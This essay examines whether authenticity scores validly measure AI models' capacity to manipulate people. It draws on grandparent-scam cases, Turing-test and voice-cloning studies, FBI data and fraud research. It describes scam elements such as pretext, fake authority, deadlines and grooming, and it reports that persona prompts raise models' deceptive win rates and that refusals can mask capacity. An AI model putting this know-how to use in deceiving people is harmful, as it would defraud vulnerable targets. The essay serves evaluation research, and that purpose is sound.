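# Is sounding authentic a valid measure of a model's capacity to manipulate people?

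## Authenticity, manipulation and what makes a measure valid

Developers and outside researchers test AI models for the capacity to manipulate people. Some of these evaluations produce an authenticity score, a rating or detection rate that shows how often people or AI judges take a model's output for genuine. A model scores well if readers mistake its messages for human writing, letters from a real bank or the words of someone they know. These scores are easy to collect, but it is harder to establish whether they track a model's ability to get people to click, disclose information or pay. A telephone fraud that predates these models illustrates the difficulty.

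### The family-emergency scam

In the family-emergency scam, or grandparent scam, a caller poses as a relative in sudden trouble and asks for money. Schildhorn (2023), in *Testimony before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, described one such call, which he received in February 2020 while driving to his law office in Philadelphia. The caller, whom he took for his son Brett, was crying. He said he had been arrested after hitting a pregnant woman's car, and he asked Schildhorn to call his public defender right away. A man posing as the defender called before Schildhorn could look him up. At another number, a man who answered as the county courthouse confirmed the case and said the judge had cut the bail to $90,000. The supposed defender then asked Schildhorn to wire $9,000 quickly, because he was leaving for the airport in two hours. Schildhorn had no time to think until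 he was on the way to the bank. He called his daughter-in-law, and some minutes later the real Brett appeared on a video call, unhurt.

The call combined five elements. The voice sounded like Brett's. The accident was the pretext, the invented story that gives the target a reason to do what the caller asks. The lawyer lent authority, and the deadline left little time for checking. The fifth element was the existing bond between father and son, on which the others depended. Only the voice, and perhaps some of the lawyer's patter, is a matter of stylistic fidelity, meaning how closely a message's language, layout or voice matches that of the genuine sender. The accident story has premise alignment, meaning that it fits what the target already expects and worries about.

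In September 2018 callers had tried almost the same story on Thomas and Elfriede Flavin, a retired couple, but the voice did not sound like their grandson, AP reported in *Imposter Scams Bilking Consumers of Millions* (2019). Their daughter told the Senate that the callers explained the difference by saying he had broken his nose in the crash (*Prepared testimony of Erika Flavin*, 2019). The couple sent $10,000 for bail. Two days later the supposed lawyer rang to say that the pregnant woman in the other car had lost her baby and that bail was now $50,000, so they sent more. They made a third payment, of $30,544, for damage to the cars. Thomas Flavin remembered his own parents putting up their house as bail for his brother in the 1960s, and he decided to pay as long as he had the money. He balked only at a fourth request, for $20,000 to save the lawyer's career, which he thought was no business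 of his.

| Part | The Flavins, 2018 | Schildhorn, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Unlike the grandson's, with a broken nose as the excuse | Like the son's, down to the cadence |
| Pretext | Arrest after a crash with a pregnant woman | Arrest after a crash with a pregnant woman |
| Authority | "Public defender" | "Public defender" and "courthouse" |
| Pressure | "Gag order" and mounting charges | Two hours before a flight |
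| Bond | Grandparents and grandson | Father and son |
| Loss | $80,544 | None |

The Flavins lost most of a retirement fund to the worse imitation, while Schildhorn lost nothing to the better one. Two calls are weak evidence about averages, and these differed in more than the voice. The Flavins believed that a court had forbidden them to discuss the case, so they never made the kind of phone call that rescued Schildhorn. It is also uncertain whether Schildhorn heard a cloned voice. He inferred that the callers used AI from how exact the voice was, but his "son" also mentioned a possible broken nose, an excuse for sounding different that a caller with a perfect copy wouldn't need. Either the callers kept an excuse they no longer needed, or the voice was less exact than it seemed to a frightened father.

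Fraudsters were running successful grandparent scams before they had usable voice cloning. The U.S. Attorney's Office reported in *Canadian National Who Ran ‘Grandparent Scam’ that Swindled U.S. Senior Citizens Sentenced* (2019) that a ring active in 2012 owed $519,400 in restitution to more than 80 victims. Its members telephoned and pretended to be the grandchild or the grandchild's lawyer. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center warned of the same mixture of accident, fake attorney, urgency and secrecy in *Telephone Scam Alleging a Relative Is in a Financial or Legal Crisis* (2014). The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) counted $41 million in reported losses to people posing as family and friends in 2018, up from $26 million the year before.

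Later cases used a cloned voice to tell the same kind of story. *Florida Woman Loses $15K to AI Voice Scam Mimicking Daughter in Distress* (Truță, 2025) describes a mother who heard what sounded like her daughter sobbing about a crash and an injured pregnant woman. A "lawyer" then asked for $15,000 in bail, which the mother paid. OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Scam Defrauds Florida Woman of $15,000* (2025) lists the case as an AI incident, though some of the press coverage it collects describes the use of AI only as likely.

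Human impostors also still run scams. In August 2025, federal prosecutors charged thirteen people over a call centre in the Dominican Republic where, they allege, "openers" followed a script to pose as a grandchild and "closers" posed as an attorney. *Thirteen Individuals Charged for Operating Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, reports over 400 victims and more than $5 million in losses, and does not mention cloned voices.

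So a matching voice is not necessary, though it may still help a good deal. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, reported the case of a Californian mother who heard what she took to be her daughter in a panic, followed a caller's orders for five hours and wired $5,400. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher whom Arshad interviewed, finds that people become less guarded when a voice's timbre resembles that of someone they know. We cannot tell from any collection of cases how much the resemblance adds once the story and the bond are in place, because the cases that reach the press or a courtroom are mostly the ones that worked, and nobody counts the calls where the person hung up.

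### Three senses of "authentic"

Evaluators use the word "authentic" for three properties, and a message can have one without the others.

A message may sound human, in that readers cannot tell whether a person or a program produced it. This is an achievement for an AI model, and it matters when people would end the conversation if they knew they were talking to a machine. But it is a limited measure of skill at fraud, because everyone in the 2012 ring was human and would have passed such a test even on the calls that brought in no money.

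A message may instead sound like it comes from a real institution. The man who answered Schildhorn's call as the county courthouse was trying to achieve this kind of authenticity, as was the "defender" who sent a listing in a well-known directory of lawyers to prove that he existed. In email, it comes from letterhead, layout and official tone. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the FBI's report for 2025 describes chat generators that produce official-sounding emails in the style of a company's executives.

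The remaining sense of "authentic" is sounding like a particular person, which a fraudster can attempt by cloning a voice or imitating a colleague's writing. In the same summary, distress scams that used AI accounted for more than $5 million in claimed losses. An FTC alert illustrates the danger with a listener who knows about grandparent scams but is fooled anyway because the caller sounds just like the grandson.

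These senses of authenticity need different judges. Any reader can guess whether a text is human. To judge an imitation of a bank's email, it helps to have seen the bank's real ones, and only someone who knows the grandson or has a recording of him can judge an imitation of his voice. A panel of strangers who rate a message as "convincing" may therefore not be measuring what the target would notice. Elfriede Flavin was the ideal judge, and the voice did not convince her. She complied because the callers had a story ready to explain why it sounded wrong.

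### Manipulation, persuasion, deception and compliance

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), distinguishes several kinds of influence. Persuasion, the broad category, is any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion uses facts and reasons that the person is free to examine. Manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or by misrepresenting the facts so that informed reasoning is impossible. Deception, the deliberate creation of a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. Coercion is separate because it forcibly narrows the person's options.

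The scam fits this scheme. The Flavins believed that a grandson was in jail and that bail was refundable, and they had the money, so paying was sensible. Arguably, the callers didn't subvert the couple's reasoning and only fed it false premises. Akbulut and colleagues would still count the call as manipulation, because the callers lied to get round an informed decision. The gag order makes this easier to see, because it had no bearing on whether the story was true and was there to stop the couple from finding out.

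Compliance means doing what the message asks, such as clicking, disclosing, installing or paying. It is an outcome, while manipulation is a way of producing outcomes, and either can occur without the other. If a man who really is in jail asks his grandmother for bail money and she sends it, she has complied without being manipulated. A fraudster who tells the same story to someone who hangs up has tried to manipulate them without getting compliance. So compliance is good evidence of successful manipulation only when the method was manipulative. A phishing test meets this condition by design, because the email is fake and nobody who knew that would have reason to click. A conversation about tax policy may not meet it, because a person who changes their mind may have heard a good argument.

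Capacity also differs from inclination. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish efficacy, how often a model's influence succeeds, from propensity, how often the model uses manipulative tactics. A model that rarely lies unless a user instructs it to has a low propensity, but it might be very effective for a fraud ring that gives it that instruction. Anyone worried about misuse therefore needs to know the model's capacity, meaning the efficacy it could reach if someone set it to the task. Efficacy also depends on the person the model is trying to influence. Akbulut and colleagues call manipulation "dyadic", meaning that an attempt succeeds only if that person actually changes their view. A score that judges assign to the text alone doesn't measure whether this happens.

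### What makes a measure valid

Psychologists faced this kind of problem long before AI. Intelligence and anxiety are constructs, properties that nobody can observe directly, and a test of either produces a score whether or not it measures the right thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. The classic treatment is *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which followed four years of work by an American Psychological Association committee on what test makers should investigate before publishing a test.

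The simplest check compares the test with a criterion, the real outcome that the tester cares about. Cronbach and Meehl describe the routine: give the test, obtain an independent measure of the criterion on the same subjects, and compute a correlation. If the criterion comes later, the study is one of predictive validity; if both come at about the same time, it is one of concurrent validity. For messages, let *x* be each message's authenticity score and *y* the share of its recipients who complied. The correlation is

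*r* = cov(*x*, *y*) / (*s*ₓ · *s*ᵧ),

the covariance of the two divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 through 0, where there is no linear relation, to 1, where the points lie on a rising straight line. An authenticity score passes this check if the messages that judges rate as more genuine are also the ones that more recipients obey.

If ten models all fool between 95 and 97 percent of readers, the differences between them are mostly noise. The correlation *r* will then be near zero even if authenticity matters enormously, because the sample contains no clumsy messages that would fail. A low correlation among excellent fakes and a high one in a sample that also includes terrible fakes can both be correct. Interpreting such a figure therefore requires knowing how much the quality of the study's messages varied.

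Often no single criterion is enough to validate a measure. Clicks on one email in one company, for example, are weak evidence of a capacity to manipulate people in general. Cronbach and Meehl developed construct validity for this situation. They proposed spelling out what the property should predict in many settings and then testing those predictions. The tests provide stronger evidence when the outcomes differ from one another. A measure of manipulative capacity that predicted clicks at work, payments by phone and passwords disclosed in a chat would be more credible than one that predicted three kinds of click.

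Agreement among judges is much weaker support. If two panels of readers give the same messages the same authenticity scores, the scores are reliable, meaning that repeating the procedure gives the same result. Validity requires agreement between methods that have little in common, such as readers' ratings and records of bank transfers. Psychologists also check that a test's results differ from those of tests for other properties. If authenticity scores rank models in exactly the same order as a grammar test would, they measure writing skill.

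Samuel Messick, a psychologist who worked on educational testing, treated two faults as the main threats to construct validity. One is construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out part of the property it is meant to measure, such as a driving test with no time on the road. An authenticity score could have this fault because it covers the voice on the telephone but not the accident, the deadline or the family bond. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where something outside the property affects the results, such as when long word problems in a mathematics test lower slow readers' scores. An authenticity score could reflect judges' own beliefs about how machines write, so that a typo raises a message's rating without making anyone more likely to pay.

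A test with both faults can still be useful if the part it captures matters enough, and opinions differ on whether authenticity does. One view is that evaluators should score authenticity, because a message that the target recognises as fake will fail however good its story. Another, which draws on fraud research, is that who complies depends on the circumstances of the fraud, so a message need only be plausible enough for the pretext, the pressure and the relationship to take effect. The third is that evaluators should show people a model's messages, under ethical safeguards, and measure what they do.

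## The case for scoring how authentic a message sounds

The case for authenticity scores begins with how readily people believe each other. Truth-default theory, which the deception researcher Timothy Levine first presented in 2012, holds that people normally accept what others tell them without asking whether it is true. Levine thinks this habit serves people well, because most communication is honest and presuming honesty makes it efficient, but it also leaves them open to the occasional liar. People drop the presumption when a trigger makes them wonder whether the other person is deceiving them. A trigger can be a tip-off from a third party or, on this view, a message that sounds wrong.

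The argument runs as follows:

1. People believe a message by default and examine it only when something makes them suspicious.
2. With fake messages, that something has often been a cue in the language, layout or voice. A cue is an observable feature that can reveal a message as fake, such as a spelling error or a robotic tone.
3. AI models can write and speak without these cues, and some models do so more reliably than others.
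4. The cues that judges notice in a test are the ones that a target would notice in real life.
5. People who do not become suspicious are more likely to comply.

If all five premises hold, a model whose messages pass for genuine removes one of people's main defences against fraud, and its authenticity score is a reasonable estimate of its capacity to make them comply.

Different evidence tests each premise. Research on fraud victims can show whether people believe messages by default, and whether those who became suspicious did so because of the wording or something else (premises 1 and 2). Detection studies, in which people try to tell a model's output from the real thing, test whether models have lost the cues (premise 3). Field experiments that improve a phishing email's wording and count the clicks test premises 2 and 5 together, because better wording can raise compliance only if the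 flaws were causing suspicion and the suspicion was stopping people. Experiments with pretexts, authority, deadlines and relationships also test premise 5, by showing how much compliance varies among messages that sound equally genuine. Studies test premise 4, and with it the conclusion, when they score several models' messages and also record what recipients do.

Levine's theory is awkward support for the second premise, because he rejects the idea that watching for verbal and nonverbal cues is the best way to catch a liar. He says that relying on them makes people poor lie detectors. Street, who has written on the same bias toward belief, cites research in which people spot lies at rates only marginally above chance and improve only modestly with training. If people were never much good at using cues, a model that removes them takes away a weak defence. A defender of the premise can answer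 that this research is mostly about how liars come across, whereas a misspelled email supposedly from a bank conflicts with something the recipient already knows about banks. That answer is plausible for crude fakes but weaker for a good fake with one small slip, which a trusting reader may miss, or may excuse as the Flavins excused the voice.

### A cheap test that harms nobody

Scoring authenticity is also more practical than measuring compliance directly. Researchers only have to ask people how authentic a message sounds, rather than try to deceive them, often at their workplace.

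Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on scam calls in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, paying listeners $55 in total. They wrote four openings for fraudulent calls, including one about banking fraud and one about tax. Human speakers and a commercial speech program read each opening twice, once calmly and once urgently. The 22 listeners each labelled all 16 clips as human, AI or unsure. Every clip ended before the caller asked for anything, so nobody could come to harm. Another team could rerun the test on a newer speech program with the same scripts.

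The listeners gave the right answer 37.5 percent of the time. Bhatti and colleagues describe this as worse than chance, but they counted every "unsure" as a mistake, so picking at random among the three options would have scored 33 percent. Their more informative measure compares how often listeners answered "AI" for the artificial voices and for the human ones. By that measure, listeners could barely tell the two apart. Many listeners took pauses and filler words as signs of a human speaker, although the human and AI versions of each script contained the same ones.

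This supports the premise that models can lose the cues, at least in clips of 10 to 15 seconds and with a small panel. It did not measure compliance because the callers made no request, which is also why it was harmless.

### Passing for human in writing

The best-known test of this kind for written fakes is now dated. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024) presented a set of test prompts called DisElect and tried it on 13 models, the newest of which was Meta's Llama 3 from April 2024. In a second part, they measured what they called "humanness". The models wrote news items, account biographies, posts and replies for an imaginary campaign in the UK, some about an MP accused of misusing campaign funds and some about a false change to the date of local elections. Another research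 team wrote human versions.

Each of the 2,340 participants saw the work of one model mixed with the human texts, 15 items of each for every type of content, and labelled every item as human or AI. The score was a simple proportion:

humanness = (labels of "human" on the model's items) / (all labels on the model's items).

Nine of the 13 models scored above 50 percent. Llama 3 had the highest average, at 62 percent, followed by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro at 59 percent. Participants labelled both models' texts as human more often than they did the human-written texts beside them. The two oldest models, GPT-2 and T5, scored lowest. These results give some support to authenticity scores, which separated good imitators from bad ones and tended to rise with newer models.

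The authenticity score also reflected things that have little to do with imitation. Llama 2 and Gemma sometimes refused the task, and participants could easily recognise a refusal as AI-written. Both models would have been among the highest scorers without the refusals, so their averages greatly understated how well they could imitate for a campaign that got round them. Participants also saw 15 variations on one theme from the same model, so repetition could give away a model whose individual posts were convincing, whereas the target of a phishing email usually sees only one message.

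The formula is also not the only reasonable one. When participants labelled more AI items as human, they labelled fewer human-written items as human (a correlation of −0.92). Williams and colleagues think this is partly because participants would have expected about half of the items to come from each source. They therefore suggest another measure, the AI-written share of all the items that participants labelled human. In the experiment with left-wing posts about the MP, switching to that measure would reverse the order of the models in second, third and fourth place.

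There is a larger gap between believing that a person wrote a post and believing that the post is true, since a reader can be sure that a person wrote it and also be sure that the person is lying. The participants knew that the content was fictional, and nobody asked them whether they would have turned up to vote on the wrong day.

### The Turing test as a test of deception

A conversation gives a judge more chances to catch a fake than a single post does. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen ran a public version online for *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). With the best-performing prompt, GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 percent of games, while real people passed in only 66 percent. The judges relied mainly on linguistic style. Jones and Bergen concluded that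 the test has known limits as a measure of intelligence but is still relevant as an assessment of deception.

Two years later, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used Turing's harder design. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes and then had to choose which was human. A model's score was its win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator chose it as the human. The study covered 1,023 games with psychology undergraduates and paid online participants.

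| System | Instructions | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Adopt a humanlike persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Adopt a humanlike persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Basic | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 21% |

Jones and Bergen call the test "an exacting measure of a model's ability to deceive people", and its design supports this. The interrogator knows that one of the two conversation partners is a machine, is trying to identify it, and can compare it with a real person. The target of a fraud usually has none of these advantages. A model that can fool the interrogator should therefore easily fool someone who assumes honesty.

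But by the same reasoning, a higher score may stop mattering beyond some point. If targets barely check whether a message is genuine, a much clumsier imitator may fool them just as well. That would fit a two-stage model of compliance, in which a message first has to seem genuine enough and the pretext then persuades the target to comply.

The test also covers only one false belief, that the machine is a person. Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. This raised its score, but rudeness probably would not help anyone obtain a stranger's bank details.

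GPT-4.5's win rate doubled when its instructions described a persona, so the score measures the model and its instructions together. A low score may only mean that the evaluator did not try hard enough to find instructions that bring out the model's capacity. Jones and Bergen consider it "a distinction without a difference" whether the credit goes to the model or to the people who wrote the instructions. They are right about misuse, since a fraudster can write instructions too.

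The choice of judges also mattered. Llama with a persona won 65 percent of its games against the online participants but only 45 percent against the undergraduates. Jones and Bergen suggest one reason is that the undergraduates could ask about things that students at the same university would know. This shared knowledge is relevant to the fourth premise because the judges in a test are often strangers. GPT-4.5 still won 69 percent of its games against the undergraduates, so shared knowledge was a limited defence.

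### Cloned voices

The argument for scoring authenticity seems most natural for voice, because many people would trust a familiar voice over any email. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes that people can't reliably detect artificial speech without technical help. However, the studies behind such conclusions address two different questions, and the answers differ.

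Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service. One group of 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether both were of the same person. They usually matched a clone to its source, and they rarely confused two different people with similar voices. A second group of 300 heard single clips, judged whether each was real or AI-generated, and recognised the clones as artificial about 61 percent of the time. The clones were better at sounding like their source than at sounding human. Part of that gap may exist because the first group did not know that any of the voices were artificial. Most people who answer a telephone are in the same position.

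Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, asked 1,290 listeners the first of these questions, using recordings of 100 public figures and clones from a different commercial system. The clones fooled fewer people than in the earlier study, but fewer people also recognized the real voices, and listeners often failed to match two real recordings of the same speaker. Tang and Groh point out that a clone can be indistinguishable from a real recording and still not sound like the person it copies. An evaluator who asks only whether a voice sounds human would miss that failure.

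In 78 percent of the judgments in Tang and Groh's study, the listener had not correctly named the speaker. A grandmother who has heard a voice for twenty years would recognize it more easily, but she may not be harder to fool. Earlier research cited in the study found that listeners tend to mistake one speaker for two, and that they do so less when they know the voice. She may therefore be more willing than a stranger to attribute a slight difference to a cold or a bad phone connection.

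Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that whether listeners judged a voice to be human depended on which other voices they heard. Fifty listeners heard 40 human recordings mixed with generic AI voices, which did not copy a specific person, and labelled 81 percent of the human recordings as human. Another fifty heard the same human recordings mixed with voice clones and labelled 62 percent of the human recordings as human. In a third run with all three kinds of voice, listeners labelled clones as human 12 percentage points more often than in the second run.

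| Study | Question | Clones | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Same speaker as in another recording? | 83% yes (median listener) | 100% yes (median listener) |
| Tang and Groh | Same speaker as in another recording? | 59% yes | 69% yes |
| Barrington and colleagues | Real or AI-generated? | 39% "real" | 67% "real" |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and humans only | Human or AI-generated? | 58% "human" | 62% "human" |
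| Lavan and colleagues, generic AI voices added | Human or AI-generated? | 70% "human" | 72% "human" |

This weakens the claim that authenticity tests are repeatable. An evaluator can repeat a test exactly, with the same comparison clips, but a model that scores 70 percent in one laboratory is not necessarily a better imitator than a model that scores 58 percent in another. Reporting the real recordings' score beside the fakes' score helps, because the gap between the two stayed small in both of Lavan's runs with clones.

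Lavan and colleagues also found evidence that bears on the fifth premise. Before telling listeners that any of the voices were artificial, they asked them to rate how trustworthy each one sounded on a scale from 0 to 100. The generic AI voices averaged 57.9 and the human voices 53.8. The same listeners later rated the AI voices as far less real, at 45 against 64. The speakers were reading sentences about rainbows, and rating a voice as trustworthy is very different from sending someone money, but ranking these voices by realness would have put them in the wrong order even for trust.

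### When a program does the judging

Human panels cost less than field experiments but take longer than automated rating. An evaluator can instead ask a second AI model to read thousands of phishing emails and rate how genuine each one looks. This adds a step to the argument, because the second model's ratings have to match what people would perceive, and those perceptions still have to predict what people do.

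The first of these links can be tested, and it holds better for some tasks than for others. For the DisElect prompts, Williams and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo sort the models' answers into refusals, evasions, incoherent text and compliance with the instruction. On 100 answers they labelled by hand, it was 96 percent accurate for refusals and 86 percent for the other categories. But a refusal is usually plain from the text, whereas whether an email looks genuine depends on the reader, so scores for authenticity can only be checked against human judgments.

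Tang and Groh used such a key for voices to test eleven speech models as judges. Each model compares two recordings and computes how similar the speakers are. The best model accounted for 61 percent of the variation in listeners' answers that was not chance disagreement. It also matched the majority's verdict more often than 72 percent of individual listeners did, so it is a reasonable substitute for one listener but cannot fully replace a group.

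The models' accuracy at recognising speakers was a poor guide to how well they predicted listeners' answers. One with a 12 percent error rate predicted them as well as models with error rates below 2 percent. The same could be true of an AI judge of phishing emails. It might be excellent at telling real emails from fake ones because it notices signs that no hurried employee would see. It would then give fake emails low ratings because of signs that don't protect anyone from being fooled.

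### What the FBI counted

Official warnings support the premise that cues are disappearing. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) states that AI-made content is "becoming increasingly difficult to detect and easier to make". It describes romance scammers who use chat generators to seem more believable. Workers in scam operations also use AI to polish their language. Some cues survive, however. The FBI also describes online job interviews in which an applicant's lips do not match the sound, or a cough is heard when nobody on camera is coughing.

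People can protect themselves without noticing such flaws. Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, relays a November warning from the FTC about cloned voices and advises readers to check any unexpected request for money through a phone number or app they already trust. This check works however convincing the voice is, as long as something prompts the person to make it.

In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that it classed as AI-related, with losses of $893 million. They made up about 2 percent of all complaints and 4 percent of all reported losses. These figures do not prove that convincing fakes cost people money, although they are the ones journalists and campaigners are most likely to cite as proof. The FBI applies the label when the "information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The count can therefore include both a victim who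 heard a clone of her daughter's voice and one who only later suspects that a chatbot wrote the messages. It could also include someone who put money into a sham company that promised to trade shares with AI, even if people wrote every word of the pitch. That possibility matters because investment scams account for $632 million of the losses.

Criminals who used AI may have made more money because they reached more people, not because their messages sounded more authentic. The FBI reports that investment scammers use AI to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each victim. A fraudster who reaches ten times as many people will take more money even if the messages are no better than before. Separating the effect of authenticity from the effect of volume would require knowing how many people received each kind of message and how many of them paid. Complaints don't provide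 those numbers because they come only from people who noticed a crime and reported it.

One would expect official-sounding prose to help most in business email compromise, in which a fraudster often poses as an executive or a supplier. The AI label covers 135 of the category's 24,768 complaints and about 1 percent of its $3 billion in losses. These figures may understate AI's role, because the more authentic a fake is, the less likely it is to be counted as AI. Someone who takes an AI-written email for the boss's own has no reason to mention AI, and the FBI believes that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI was involved.

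## The case from fraud research that circumstances decide who complies

Criminologists and psychologists who study fraud mostly ask why people pay. The look or sound of the message is a small part of their answers, which focus more on what the victim wanted at the time, what story the fraudster told, how long the victim had to think and whether anyone else knew. If these circumstances decide who complies, a model that is better at choosing a pretext or keeping a conversation going could be more dangerous than one with a higher authenticity score.

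This view rests on a great deal of case material and only a few experiments.

### Fraud as a sequence of steps

Criminologists often describe a crime as a script, the ordered steps an offender must complete for it to succeed. A burglary script might run from choosing a house to selling the goods, and the burglar can fail at any step. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath, 2024) similarly divides phishing into five phases: collecting targets, collecting information about them, creating the emails, sending them, and checking and improving the results. An authenticity score covers part of one phase. A model's perfect imitation of a bank email will still get few clicks if most recipients have no account there.

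Slower frauds, such as romance fraud, have longer scripts. The best-known script for romance fraud comes from *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model* (Whitty, 2013), for which Whitty interviewed 20 people, 16 of whom had lost between £300 and £240,000. In her model, the victim hopes to find an ideal partner and comes across a dating profile that seems to describe one. The fraudster grooms the victim, often for months, with romantic emails, daily instant messages and encouragement to share secrets. Towards the end of the grooming, he may ask for a gift to test whether the victim will comply. He then asks for money, often after a sudden crisis such as a car accident on the way to the airport. Whitty calls this request the sting.

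By that point the victims had seen plenty of evidence about whether the person was genuine, and some of it suggested fraud. One woman thought she was in touch with an American general about to fly from Iraq to Amsterdam, but the boarding pass he sent her was for a Nigerian airline. When she told him it reminded her of the Nigerian email scam, he said that a Nigerian ambassador was involved in his work, and she accepted that. Whitty explains such episodes by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people can relieve by explaining one of them away.

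The victims Whitty interviewed did care about authenticity, though. Many asked for proof, and the fraudsters sent boarding passes, local news and letterheads copied from real organisations. She therefore doubts the common theory that fraud victims respond to emotion and ignore the facts. A fraudster without documents might well have lost some of these people. The interviews suggest that attachment makes people judge a forgery more leniently, but they don't show that its quality is irrelevant.

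One man in the sample broke off contact after two weeks, when his correspondent claimed to be on a business trip to Nigeria and needed money. Whitty realized during the interview that another fraudster, supposedly living in Romania, was deceiving him at the same time. This one had waited more than a year before asking for anything, and the man believed the relationship was real. His knowledge of scams was the same in both cases. This is the closest the study comes to a controlled comparison, although the two fraudsters may have differed in more than patience.

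The study's main weakness is that it lacks a proper comparison group. Only four participants lost no money, which is too few, and even they had felt taken in. Nobody in the sample had glanced at a fake profile and moved on. The model is also circular. Whitty writes that victims paid if the fraudster had groomed them successfully and otherwise tried to leave. If payment is the only sign that grooming succeeded, the claim that grooming decides who pays cannot be proved false. To test it, someone would have to rate the grooming before the fraudster asked for money.

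Whitty's model nevertheless became the field's dominant framework, according to *What do we know about online romance fraud studies?*, Lazarus, Whittaker and colleagues' review of research from 2000 to 2021. They found that most studies focused on victims and only eight on offenders. That matters because offenders know about the attempts that failed, which is one reason interviews with workers in scam compounds are valuable.

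Studying the messages is another way to avoid the problem of memory. Carter (2021), in *Distort, Extort, Deceive and Exploit*, analysed the language of a romance fraud as it unfolded. The fraudster planted information early on, presented the demands as part of a story about health, and urged secrecy for the sake of the relationship. The fraud depended heavily on language, but stylistic fidelity hardly applies, because a romance fraudster usually invents a lover and so has no genuine sender to imitate. Much the same is true of "pig butchering", in which a fraudster builds up trust before steering the victim into a fake investment. Asyalı and colleagues (2026), in *Fake it till you make it*, propose a stage model of pig butchering that centres on trust, commitment and the victim's wish for self-improvement.

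### Seven principles from staged cons

Face-to-face cons offer a different kind of evidence because researchers can watch them. Paul Wilson co-presented *The Real Hustle*, a BBC programme that restaged several hundred frauds on unsuspecting members of the public, filmed them with hidden cameras and then gave the money back. He and the Cambridge computer scientist Frank Stajano drew seven principles from these frauds, which they presented in *Understanding scam victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2009) as lessons for people who design secure computer systems.

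| Principle | What the fraudster relies on | Example from the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | People overlook risks while they pursue something they want | Job seekers give a fake agency their bank details |
| Social compliance | People seldom question authority | "Police officers" take a jeweller's necklace as evidence |
| Herd | Other people seem to be taking the same risk | Accomplices win at a rigged card game |
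| Dishonesty | Victims who tried to cheat won't go to the police | Buyers pay for a gadget that "tops up" travel cards |
| Deception | People accept what fits the setting | A man in a fluorescent jacket "parks" cars and steals them |
| Need and greed | Strong wishes make people easy to steer | A barman hides most of a reward so that he can keep it |
| Time | People reason less when they have to hurry | Bidders at a fast-moving fake auction buy in haste |

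Only the deception principle is mainly about looking genuine, and the programme's disguises were often crude. For one episode, the crew built a fake cash machine on a busy street. A queue formed before they had finished, while the door was still open and someone was handing a coffee to the presenter inside. Once the machine was running, it captured the details of 25 cards in a couple of hours. Stajano and Wilson attribute this to people going through the normal motions as long as the fraudsters fit the scenario. In this report's terms, this is premise alignment, because people don't look very closely at a machine in a place where they expect one.

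Their account also allows that cues can matter. They write that someone who knows a bank's real website will keep using a fake one unless something unexpected happens. A misspelled heading could be enough. Passers-by may overlook signs that a cash machine is unfinished because they want cash and have never had reason to distrust one, but employees who have had years of phishing training may check an email more carefully.

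The main weakness is that Stajano and Wilson started from cons that worked and don't report how many people avoided each one. Editing for television made the selection worse. One applicant at the fake recruitment agency refused to write down anything a fraudster could use, because she worked with the police to help fraud victims, and the producer cut her from the programme despite Wilson's protests. The choice of seven principles is also a matter of judgement. Early drafts had six, and they added time pressure after reading research on how people decide in a hurry. Some of their support for social compliance comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience to authority rather than from the programme.

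### What victims say, and what they do

*The psychology of scams* (2009) provides more varied evidence. Lea, Fischer and Evans, psychologists at the University of Exeter, carried out the research for the Office of Fair Trading, the British consumer regulator. They studied mass-marketed scams such as bogus lotteries and miracle cures, using interviews, an analysis of real scam letters, questionnaires and an experiment.

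The 25 victims interviewed gave reasons that support both explanations, circumstances and apparent authenticity. One blamed the deadline: "If I'd taken time, I would've thought myself out of it." Another mentioned the quality of the paper and the envelope. In an earlier survey by the regulator, 32 percent of victims said they had responded because the marketing looked legitimate and professional, 30 percent because it had caught them off guard, and 13 percent because the prospect of a bargain or prize excited them. Taken at face value, this is good evidence for scoring authenticity.

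Victims' explanations are hard to trust, however. They may not know why they believed a letter, and "it looked real" is less embarrassing to say than "I was greedy". Hindsight can also make the deadline seem more important than it was. The Exeter team acknowledged that victims might misremember their reasons or try to make a good impression.

Some victims paid without being convinced. One man said he knew he wouldn't get the prize of about £5,800, but he sent £12 to claim it because the stake was so small by comparison. The researchers call this a long-odds gamble. Others hid their payments from family and friends, as though they expected someone to talk them out of it. A panel could have correctly given these letters a low authenticity score, and they would still have brought in money.

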